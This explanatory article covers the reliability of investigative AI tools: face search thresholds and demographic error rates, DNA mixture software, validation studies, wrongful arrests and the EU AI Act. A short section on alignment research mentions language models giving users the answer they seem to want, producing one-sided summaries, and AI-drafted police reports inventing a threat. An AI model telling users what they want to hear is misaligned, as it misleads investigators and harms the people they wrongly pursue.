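# Trustworthiness requirements for AI tools in forensic and other high-stakes investigations

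## Investigative AI tools and what it means to rely on them

Investigative AI tools help police officers, forensic laboratories and lawyers find, compare or describe evidence. Some search photographs for a face. Others estimate whose DNA is in a stain, check whether a recording is genuine, sort the contents of a seized phone, or draft a police report. Trustworthiness requirements are the conditions that such a tool, and the people around it, should meet before anyone acts on its results. A wrong result can lead to an arrest, a charge or a prison sentence.

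People in the field disagree about what counts as AI. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AI broadly as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) uses an even broader definition, which excludes no system for being too simple. Some practitioners, however, would not call DNA software AI. The label matters little, since an automated method needs much the same checking whatever its vendor calls it.

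### The main kinds of tool

**Face search** software compares a picture of an unknown person with photographs of known people and returns the closest candidates. The New York Police Department ran about 26,000 such analyses in 2025, according to a city watchdog cited in Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The department's public policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), states that the software compares an image from a case with arrest and parole photographs and that human analysts work alongside it. The department treats a match as an investigative lead, which helps investigators decide where to look but is not itself offered as proof.

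**DNA mixture software.** When three people have held the same gun, a swab from the grip yields a mixture of their DNA, some of it faint or damaged. Samples like this are hard to interpret with traditional methods. Probabilistic genotyping programs such as STRmix calculate how well different combinations of contributors would explain the laboratory's measurements. The Department of Justice notes that these programs can give different results because they use different statistics, population data and assumptions.

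**Media authentication tools** look for traces of editing or artificial generation in an image, video or sound file. An examiner might run one on a threatening voice message that the accused says someone faked with a voice-cloning program. Some tools perform much better than others, and the value of a result depends on the kind of file and the circumstances of the case.

**Document review.** Software can find photographs of weapons on a hard drive, search messages by topic, or translate them. Police in Cape May County, New Jersey, used AI to look for clues that detectives may have overlooked in the decades-old case of a missing 11-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

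**Language models that summarise or draft.** A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. Axon, a police equipment company, sells Draft One, which uses such a model to draft reports from body-camera audio. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, describe a test on a past Australian case. In the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman said there had been no threats. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing a similar program when it wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing on a television in the background.

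An invented threat is more worrying than the frog, which no reader would believe, because it reads like any other sentence in a police report and could change what a prosecutor decides to charge. This gives some reason to doubt how agencies rank their tools. The FBI classes face recognition as high-impact and summarising and transcription as low-impact, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. That ranking makes sense if summaries only save reading time, but much less so if everyone else uses the summary as the record.

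### One item of evidence, from collection to verdict

Suppose a burglar drops a phone while leaving a warehouse. An officer bags it, and that evening a language model turns her body-camera audio into a draft report, which she corrects and signs. If the draft places the phone inside the building when it was in the street, and she misses the error, everyone who later reads the file will start with a false account of where the phone was found.

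An examiner copies 40,000 messages and pictures from the phone under a warrant. Review software ranks them by likely relevance, and a detective reads the top few hundred. Probably nobody reads the rest. A video near the top, filmed inside the warehouse, shows a man's face. Face search returns twenty candidates, and the detective picks the one who lives nearby and has a record.

Further inquiries give the police grounds to take a DNA sample from him. The laboratory has already found a mixture of DNA from at least three people in a swab of the phone's case, so an analyst uses mixture software to compare the man's profile with it. Before trial, his lawyer claims that the video is fake, and an expert runs an authentication tool on it.

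A tool can influence a verdict even if its output is never presented in court. The jury sees the video and hears the DNA figure from the analyst. It may hear nothing about the face search or the ranking of the messages, because the prosecution offers neither as proof, even though this man would not be on trial without them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Everyone in that story relied on software, but whether they should have is a separate question. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes trust as an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing to be trusted. Either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her, though nothing about her justified it. Conversely,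 prejudice can lead people to disbelieve a reliable witness.

Trust in software can grow in the same groundless way. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, describes an officer who checks the first few AI-written reports against notes and recordings, but checks less after dozens of drafts seem fine. He offers no measurements to support this warning, but the logic is sound. The drafts the officer checked are some evidence that the tool works, but those she only skimmed are hardly evidence at all, because she would not have noticed an error in them.

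Many philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for software. On the account that Durán and Pozzi survey, trusting a doctor means relying on her competence and also expecting something more of her, such as goodwill or a sense of responsibility. People only rely on a car, so it does not betray them when it fails to start. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that narrow AI systems cannot respond to being trusted, so people should instead trust those who can respond and be held responsible. An investigator therefore needs grounds for relying on the tool. Trust in the fuller sense belongs, if anywhere, with the vendor, the laboratory and the analyst.

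There are two main views on what grounds people might have for relying on an AI tool. One holds that they should look inside the system and understand how it reaches its outputs. The other, computational reliabilism, accepts that some systems will stay opaque and looks for outside signs that they produce correct results: technical robustness, fit with established scientific practice, and acceptance by the relevant scientists after scrutiny. The second view is attractive because people already rely on many instruments they could not explain. However, it is harder to apply in criminal investigations because it requires good evidence of performance, and investigations produce little of that by themselves.

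### Five properties, and how they come apart

A European Union expert group lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now updating, has a similar list that includes safety, privacy and fairness. Five properties bear most directly on whether a result is right and whether anyone can contest it.

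*Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A tool is therefore reliable only for particular uses. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain that performance when material is degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. A face matcher that does well on passport photographs but badly on dim security footage is reliable for border control but not robust enough for most burglary investigations.

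*Interpretability* means that a person can follow the model's actual steps from input to result. NIST uses the word more loosely, for what an output means to its user, and calls an account of the mechanism "explainability". *Transparency* is the availability of the information needed to examine the tool, including its data, tests, versions and records. *Accountability* means that a named person or body must answer for a result and that there is a way to correct it.

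A tool can have one of these and lack another. For example, a commercial face matcher may score very well in tests, but if the vendor protects it as a trade secret, the user may not know its design, its training data or how the vendor evaluated it (Lampert, *Reliability and Explainability of AI*). The matcher may well be accurate, but a defence lawyer who suspects that it handles her client's photograph badly lacks the information to check.

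A one-line rule for spotting fake videos might flag a file as suspicious if it carries no record of the camera that made it. The rule is transparent because anyone can read it in full, but it is often wrong, since many messaging apps strip that information from genuine videos. NIST describes both accurate but opaque systems and transparent but inaccurate ones as undesirable.

An outsider can discover in an afternoon that the readable rule is bad, but must either get access to the closed matcher to test it or take someone's word for how well it works. Accountability can be missing in either case. New York police policy requires peer review and a supervisor's approval before a face search candidate goes to investigators, yet the department's Intelligence Division marked about a third of its searches in 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review. The watchdog found the written rules ambiguous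 on this point, and that ambiguity is also a gap in accountability.

### False positives, false negatives and the likelihood ratio

A false positive occurs when a tool reports a match that doesn't exist, and a false negative occurs when it misses a real one. Suppose a face search tool names either one person or nobody, and a tester runs 200 searches on it. In 100 searches, the person in the picture is in the photograph collection, and the tool names the right person 90 times and nobody 10 times. In the other 100, the person is not in the collection, but the tool still names someone 5 times. The tool's false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 5%.

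The false positive rate is the share of searches *with no true match* in which the tool reports a match. Confusing it with the share of reported matches that are wrong is a serious mistake. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they are looking for is in the collection in only 100 of them. The tool finds that person in 90 of the 100. It also names an innocent person in 5% of the other 900, or 45 searches. So 45 of the 135 reported matches, or one in three, are wrong, even though the tool's false positive rate is 5%.

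The likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a finding supports one proposition over a rival. It is the probability of the finding if the first proposition is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here the finding is "the tool named someone", and the propositions are that the person is, or is not, in the collection:

0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18

A reported match is 18 times more probable if the person is in the collection than if he is not. Before the search, the odds that he was in the collection were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, rather than 18 to 1, that the match is correct. The count of 90 right and 45 wrong gives the same odds. An investigator can use the ratio to update her initial odds, but she has to base those initial odds on the rest of the case.

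DNA mixture software reports the same kind of number. It might compare the proposition that the defendant contributed to the sample with the proposition that an unknown person from the relevant population did. A ratio of a million means that the laboratory's findings are a million times more probable if the defendant contributed than if the unknown person did. It does not mean that there is a one in a million chance that he is innocent, and it does not show how his DNA got onto the phone, which he may have borrowed a week earlier.

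### Why investigations are a hard case

The tester could count errors because she knew who was in every picture. Detectives have no such list of correct answers, and many cases end without anyone learning what happened. A conviction or guilty plea is a poor check on the tool because the tool's result may have helped bring it about. False negatives are even harder to notice. If face search misses the burglar, the case stays open and nobody has a reason to ask why.

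Investigators rarely learn from ordinary casework that an AI tool was wrong, whereas someone who finds a legitimate email in the junk folder knows at once that the spam filter made a mistake. Laboratories therefore have to test AI tools on material where they know the truth, but good test material is scarce. The Department of Justice lists the limited supply of real or realistic forensic data among the reasons AI has spread slowly in forensic analysis.

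The people harmed by an investigative tool's errors did not choose the tool. Market pressure weeds out many bad consumer products because users can switch, as a driver does when a navigation app keeps failing. That pressure is weak for investigative tools. The agency that buys face search software benefits from the time it saves, while a person wrongly singled out by a search cannot switch vendors and may never learn that the search took place.

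Some errors come to light quickly, as when police arrest someone after a mistaken face match and the person turns out to have been elsewhere. Others take years, like the faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose data British courts relied on to convict sub-postmasters. A long delay does more damage when the error is in software, because the same version may run in every laboratory in a country, while a careless examiner affects only their own cases. Gary Pugh, the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales, says that a quality failure can have profound consequences, particularly when it lies in a system and not an individual. In his slides, *Using AI in forensic science*, he also leaves open whether forensic AI can be validated, meaning whether testing can show with data how well it performs for a stated use.

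### General-purpose models and alignment research

That question is hardest to answer for language models. A face matcher does one task, and testers can check it on that task thousands of times. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, is built for many tasks. The same model can summarise an interview, translate a threat and suggest who is lying, but good summaries are little evidence that it can identify liars.

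Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Much of it concerns general-purpose models, but one problem it covers, that a model may give users the answer they seem to want, also matters in detective work. An investigator who asks for the evidence against a suspect could get a fluent, one-sided summary, even from a model that makes few errors in ordinary tests.

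## Deciding what a tool's output may be used for

The harm a one-sided summary does depends on how the investigator uses it. If she only uses it to choose which interview to read first, she will soon notice what it left out. If she pastes it into an application for an arrest warrant, the judge may never see the interviews. An agency therefore has to decide what people may do with a tool's output before it can say how good the tool must be.

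Investigators put outputs to four broad uses:

| Use | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Ranking 40,000 messages by likely relevance | An estimate of how much relevant material the tool misses, and a way back to everything it ranked low |
| Lead | Naming people who resemble a face on a video | A false positive rate measured at the setting police use, and further inquiries before anyone acts against the person |
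| Coercive step | Arresting someone or searching his home | Evidence that does not derive from the tool, unless the tool's result would itself pass as proof |
| Proof | Telling a jury how strongly DNA links the defendant to a gun | Validation under casework conditions, a stated strength, and a fair chance for the defence to contest it |

Sorting looks the least dangerous, but a message that would clear a suspect does him no good if it comes 30,000th in the ranking.

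One tool can also have several uses. The same face search can help identify a dead body or lead to an arrest, and a false candidate does far more harm in the second case. Approving face search in general therefore does little to determine which uses are acceptable.

### How a lead turns into proof

In the warehouse burglary, a face search returned twenty candidates, and the detective picked the one who lived nearby and had a record. If the software searched arrest photographs, the record does not help confirm the match, because the police had arrested all twenty before.

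Suppose she now puts his photograph in a lineup with five others and shows it to a guard who saw the burglar. The software returned this man because he looks more like the burglar than almost anyone else in the collection, while the other five only fit a general description. The guard may well pick him even if he is innocent. The warrant application then states that an eyewitness identified the suspect, and a judge signs it, although nobody ever decided that a face search result was enough for an arrest.

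The guard's choice adds little to the face search lead, since both rest on the same resemblance. According to the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, lineups built on face search leads led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

A good test of corroboration is whether the evidence would probably look different if a facial recognition match were wrong. Phone location data and bank records usually pass this test. A detective's opinion that the two faces look alike does not, because a wrongly matched person also looks like the culprit.

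### Gallery, threshold and candidate list

The *probe image* is the picture of the unknown person, and the *gallery* is the collection the software searches. The software scores every picture in the gallery for similarity to the probe. It returns the pictures that score at or above a *threshold* as a *candidate list*, with the best match first. Without a threshold, the software returns the closest faces it has, even when the right person is not in the gallery.

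Suppose, to take invented figures, that a gallery holds 10 million people, and that at the chosen threshold the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. That sounds very accurate. But each search makes 10 million comparisons, so it returns about 10 false candidates:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

Suppose also that the right person is in the gallery with probability 0.5, and that the software finds him with probability 0.9 if he is. The average search then returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 right candidates, and the share of candidates who are right is:

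0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 10) ≈ 0.04

Only about 4% of the returned candidates are right, and in 55% of searches everyone on the list is the wrong person.

Corroboration has to overcome those odds. If the culprit is five times as likely as a false candidate to live in the town where the crime happened, a candidate who lives there has about an 18% chance of being the culprit. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, perhaps phone data placing him near the warehouse that night, would raise the probability from 4% to about 82%.

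A higher threshold can also increase the share of candidates who are right. Suppose it cut false matches to one in 100 million comparisons and lowered the chance of finding an enrolled person to 0.8. The average search would then return 0.1 false candidates and 0.4 right ones. Four in five candidates would be right, but the police would lose one in nine of the right matches they had before. Only a test can show whether real software can remove so many false matches while losing so few right ones.

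### The British test

British police run roughly 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. In that test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers ran the police algorithm, made by Cognitec, on pictures of 401 volunteers, with a gallery of about 180,000 images.

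With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where he or she was in the gallery. The software also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in it, and there every candidate it returned was wrong. The results, in percent, depended heavily on the threshold:

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned, all groups | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
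| False positive rate, all groups | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

At a match threshold of 0.80, a face search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery still returned a candidate about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for a white woman. This error puts people in the gallery at risk, rather than the person in the probe image. Since most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, a Black woman with an old custody photograph in the gallery is especially likely to be returned by mistake.

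A strict threshold also produces unequal results across racial groups. At 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell them which threshold the police use. However, the Home Office does say that at this threshold the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the gallery. In the table, the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police work in the range where the differences between groups are large.

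Real searches are probably also harder than the test. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and mostly well posed, and a gallery a hundred times larger gives the software a hundred times as many chances to find a lookalike.

These problems were foreseeable. NIST, which runs an ongoing public test of face recognition algorithms, reported in 2019 that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, although some search algorithms showed no detectable difference. The Cognitec software that British police use dates from 2020, and the company told Biometric Update that later upgrades have greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

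The planned replacement, from the company Idemia, did far better on the same pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it made no errors of either kind within a band of thresholds, though differences between groups appeared outside that band. But a perfect score on good photographs is weak evidence of how well the algorithm will perform on a blurred face under a hood. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to offer the algorithm to police forces in 2027.

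### Wrongful arrests and the missing checks

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a US research group, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face match, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The true number may well be higher, because arrested people can only complain about a face search if they learn about it. Much of what follows comes from civil complaints, which present only the plaintiff's side.

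Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts about 1,200 miles away in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Police in Fargo allegedly ran the photograph from a fraudulent identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. According to her complaint, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, no bank witness had named her and no transaction tied her to the thefts. The complaint also alleges that the detective never reviewed travel and financial records that placed her in Tennessee, and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage lacked. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The two departments thus differed in what they were willing to use the match for. Fargo later admitted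 investigative errors.

Robert Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the Florida restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. In his complaint, reported in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, he alleges that the officer left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application and never considered that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer, which would be unlikely for someone who lived so far away.

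A facial recognition system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driver's licence with his photograph. A police officer arrested him anyway, and speculated that Killinger had conspired with someone at the motor vehicle department. The officer has since testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

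In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. He told the New Statesman that he had never been there (*Who polices policing AI?*, 2026). Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says officers held him for nine hours.

The clearest legal statement so far comes from Alain Vizcay Osorio's case. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit in November 2026. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective, for now, the immunity that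 often protects officials from paying damages personally. This is an early ruling by a single trial court, and the detective may still win, but it gives other detectives a strong reason to check a face recognition match before making an arrest.

According to the complaints, policies in Florence, West Fargo and the state of North Dakota already barred officers from relying on a face match alone. Detroit had such a policy too, and a 2019 version quoted by the ACLU of Maryland said a result was a lead and "not to be considered a positive identification". ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that in 2023 a woman who was eight months pregnant said Detroit police had wrongly arrested her.

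### What Detroit changed

The man in that headline is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020. His lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) closed the case. The settlement attached to it replaces a general warning with rules for each step:

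- Officers may request a search only for a violent crime on a short list or a first-degree home invasion, and only with a still image. A shop theft, the crime for which police arrested Williams, would no longer qualify.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead before the detective receives it.
- A supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect before a photo lineup takes place. The officer who shows the pictures must not know which one is the suspect, and no picture may come from the face search.
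- A lead and a lineup identification together are still not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence, and two commanding officers must approve in writing.

The city also agreed to audit arrests since 2017 that followed a face search and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the settlement for four years, until June 2028.

The rule about lineups is the most important one because it keeps a resemblance from becoming an eyewitness identification. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the terms the best in the nation for agencies that insist on using the technology. The ACLU helped negotiate the terms, so it is hardly a neutral judge, but they do address the failures that harmed its client.

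### How the EU AI Act sorts these uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many tools according to their intended use. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. The law enforcement entries cover tools that police use to:

- assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- detect lies, as a polygraph is meant to
- evaluate the reliability of evidence
- assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending
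- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, which includes searching a gallery for a face from security footage.

The entry on evidence matters most to forensic laboratories. It seems clearly to cover a program that helps police judge whether a threatening voice message is fake. DNA mixture software is harder to classify because it estimates who contributed to a sample, which does not obviously count as assessing the reliability of evidence. The entry covers only tools used by or for law enforcement, so the same authentication program could be high-risk when a police expert runs it and fall outside the entry when a defence expert does.

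Developers of high-risk tools must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the design, build in logging and human oversight, and make the tools appropriately accurate and robust. Police forces must assign competent people to oversee each tool, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. A listed tool can be exempt from these duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. A program that sorts messages might qualify. However, the developer is the first to assess whether a tool qualifies, and "preparatory" can be read broadly because almost every task in an investigation prepares for another.

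The Act sets further rules for biometric identification. Police may use live face recognition in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database. For searches after the event, police generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. In the warehouse case, the detective could run her search without authorisation, but she could not arrest the man on the result alone.

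The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties, including the rule against acting on a match alone, were due in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

### Does "only a lead" excuse weak tools?

Police often respond to error rates by saying that a match is only a lead. This is fair up to a point, since detectives follow anonymous tips without knowing how often such tips are wrong. A tool that is usually wrong can still be worth using if its candidates are easy to check and the alternative is losing track of a murderer. On this view, a strict threshold discards good leads to prevent mistakes that detectives would have caught anyway.

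The defence of a loose threshold depends on investigators checking each match later, and that check is unreliable. The British police inspectorate found in 2026 that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that roughly a third of officers either thought a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, which it does not, or were unsure. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that experienced investigators generally understood the limits, but some junior ones did not know that a result was intelligence and not evidence. Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which over-reliance led to inappropriate action, and they could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed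 to any wrongful arrest.

The label also affects how police set up the tool. Police chiefs learned of the algorithm's bias in September 2024, and their national council raised the threshold to reduce it. Wilding and Boffey report that the share of searches producing a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change within weeks. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias more than a year later, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

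The forces may have been right, because blurred pictures of the right person also score low. A strict threshold could therefore lose many more true matches in casework than the 7 in 100 lost between 0.80 and 0.90 in the laboratory test. But the fall from 56% to 14% is not enough to tell, because it includes both right and wrong candidates. Someone would need to count how many candidates turned out to be the right person, and inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the tool.

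If face matches were evidence, defence lawyers would have been asking for that count for years. Calling them leads removes that pressure, so the objection is largely right about how the label works in practice. Leads should not have to meet the standard of proof, because that would rule out a great deal of useful police work. But an agency should know how often its leads are wrong at the setting it uses, and how often its officers check them. Even Detroit does not fully meet this requirement. Its police must report every week how many searches they ran and how many leads resulted, but the settlement does not require them to count how many of those leads named the wrong person.

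## Measuring how often the tool is wrong

Detroit's police could count their wrong leads only in cases where the truth eventually comes out. A validation study avoids this problem because the tester already knows the right answers, which forensic scientists call the *ground truth*. But it measures errors on the test material, and casework may be harder.

### A validation study in order

Before a laboratory uses DNA mixture software on swabs from guns, it has to write down the question and what people will do with the answer. It could ask, "Can the software tell whether a given person contributed to a mixture of up to four people, well enough for a jury to rely on?" "Does it work on mixtures?" would be too vague to test. The laboratory should also define "well enough" before it sees any results, because afterwards staff will be tempted to call whatever error rate they found good enough.

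Next, the laboratory needs samples whose contributors are known. Staff can mix DNA from volunteers in known proportions, and should include faint and damaged samples because guns often yield both. For *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022) used more than 280 mixed profiles with two to five contributors. The software has to compare each mixture with non-contributors as well as contributors, since a study with only true contributors cannot reveal a false positive.

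The laboratory then fixes the settings it will use in casework, including the software version, the instrument and the threshold below which a signal counts as noise. Results from one set-up may not apply to another. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for NIST by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which the same samples went through a rapid DNA machine and a standard laboratory process, and the same program analysed both sets of data. For nine of the 30 samples, the program's likelihood ratios appeared to differ between the two processes by a factor of at least ten billion. If staff adjust the settings to suit some of the test mixtures, they need fresh mixtures for the test itself.

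Whoever runs the test should not know the right answers. Before the program starts, an analyst often decides how many people contributed to a DNA mixture, and knowing the answers could influence that decision.

Some tools and analysts also decline to answer. Suppose a study of 200 pairs of samples, half from the same person and half from different people, gives these results:

| | Match | No match | Inconclusive |
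|---|---|---|---|
| 100 same-source pairs | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 different-source pairs | 2 | 58 | 40 |

The false positive rate is 2% across all different-source pairs, but 3.3% (2 in 60) when inconclusive results are excluded. A tool that reported every pair as inconclusive would have a false positive rate of zero, so a study should publish the whole table. Inconclusive results are four times as common for different-source pairs as for same-source pairs, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 10/40, or 0.25. A prosecutor would therefore be wrong to call an inconclusive comparison neutral, because it is some evidence in the defendant's favour.

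Finally, the laboratory reports how uncertain its error rates are and sets limits on the tool's use. If it has not tested the tool on DNA mixtures from five people, it should not use the tool on them.

### What a clean record supports

A tool that made no false positives in 300 trials may still make them. If its true false positive rate were 1%, the probability of 300 clean trials in a row would be:

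0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A tool that wrongly reports a match once in every 100 trials would still get through 300 trials without a false match about one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound for that result, because a tool with a higher error rate would achieve it less than 5% of the time. When a test produces no false matches, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

Suppose the tool also finds 95% of true matches. The likelihood ratio that the test supports for a reported match is then:

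0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95

Dividing by the observed rate of zero would have given an infinite ratio. With 3,000 error-free trials, the supported ratio rises to about 950. A ratio of a million would require more than three million error-free trials.

The trials also have to be independent. In the British face recognition test, the software produced no false positives at the strictest threshold in 3,914 searches for people outside the gallery. The shortcut gives an upper bound of about 0.08%, but the pictures came from only 401 volunteers. If the software confuses one volunteer with someone in the gallery, it will probably do so in several of that volunteer's pictures, so the searches provide less information than 3,914 independent ones would. For the same reason, the more than 2,600 analyses that Adamowicz and colleagues ran on their mixtures can't be counted as 2,600 independent tests.

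### Foundational validity and validity as applied

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the US president, examined how well several forensic methods had stood up to testing. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the council's report, drew a still-useful distinction between *foundational validity*, which is whether a method rests on reliable principles, and *validity as applied*, which is whether the person who did the work applied the method reliably in the case at hand.

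Software may have foundational validity for three-person DNA mixtures because it did well in tests on hundreds of them. The result may still be wrong if an analyst tells the software that a three-person sample came from two people. An analyst also cannot make up for an untested method by using it carefully.

Laboratories usually check their analysts with proficiency tests, which use samples whose contents the organisers already know. Butler and colleagues found that these tests mostly use DNA from one person, or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. Passing one therefore shows little about how an analyst would handle a swab from a gun with faint traces of DNA from four people.

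PCAST's insistence on testing drew criticism. In a January 2017 addendum, PCAST reported that some commentators doubted whether a forensic method needs empirical evidence to establish its validity. The *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report*, from the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' advisory board, cites reviewers who accused PCAST of misapplying statistics and ignoring existing data.

PCAST answered that experience and judgement alone can never establish how reliable a method is. This is surely right, because examiners, like detectives, rarely learn from casework which of their conclusions were wrong. The complaint about ignored data is more serious, and it matters most for DNA mixtures.

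### Scoring a tool that reports ratios

DNA mixture software reports a likelihood ratio instead of a match, which makes its errors harder to count. If the program gives a true contributor a ratio of 400, nobody can look up whether it should have been 300 or 4,000. Butler and colleagues conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the number depends on the assumptions and models used to calculate it.

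A tester can check whether a large set of likelihood ratios is *calibrated*, meaning that the strength of evidence the tool reports matches the strength its test results support. Suppose the tool reports ratios of about 100 in 200 of 1,000 same-source comparisons. It should then report them in about 2 of 1,000 different-source comparisons. If it reports them in 20, the results support a ratio of only about 10.

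The *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr, sums up a tool's performance in one number. It gives each result a penalty, which is small when the ratio points strongly the right way and large when it points strongly the wrong way:

Cllr = ½ [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

Here log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂(8) is 3. Suppose a tool produces six ratios:

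| Truth | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 100 | 0.014 |
| Same source | 10 | 0.138 |
| Same source | 0.5 | 1.585 |
| Different source | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Different source | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| Different source | 5 | 2.585 |

The average penalty is 0.579 for the same-source pairs and 0.912 for the different-source pairs, so:

Cllr = ½ (0.579 + 0.912) ≈ 0.75

A perfect tool scores 0, and a tool that always reports a ratio of 1, which gives the user no information, scores 1. This tool scores 0.75, which is only slightly better than useless, even though four of its six results support the correct conclusion.

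The two misleading ratios, 0.5 and 5, account for 93% of the total penalty. Cllr penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. If the tool had given the last pair a ratio of 5,000 instead of 5, Cllr would have been about 2.4, much worse than having no tool. Raising the correct ratio of 100 to a million would have improved the score by only about 0.002. Cllr therefore rewards caution when a tool might be wrong, which suits evidence that can send someone to prison.

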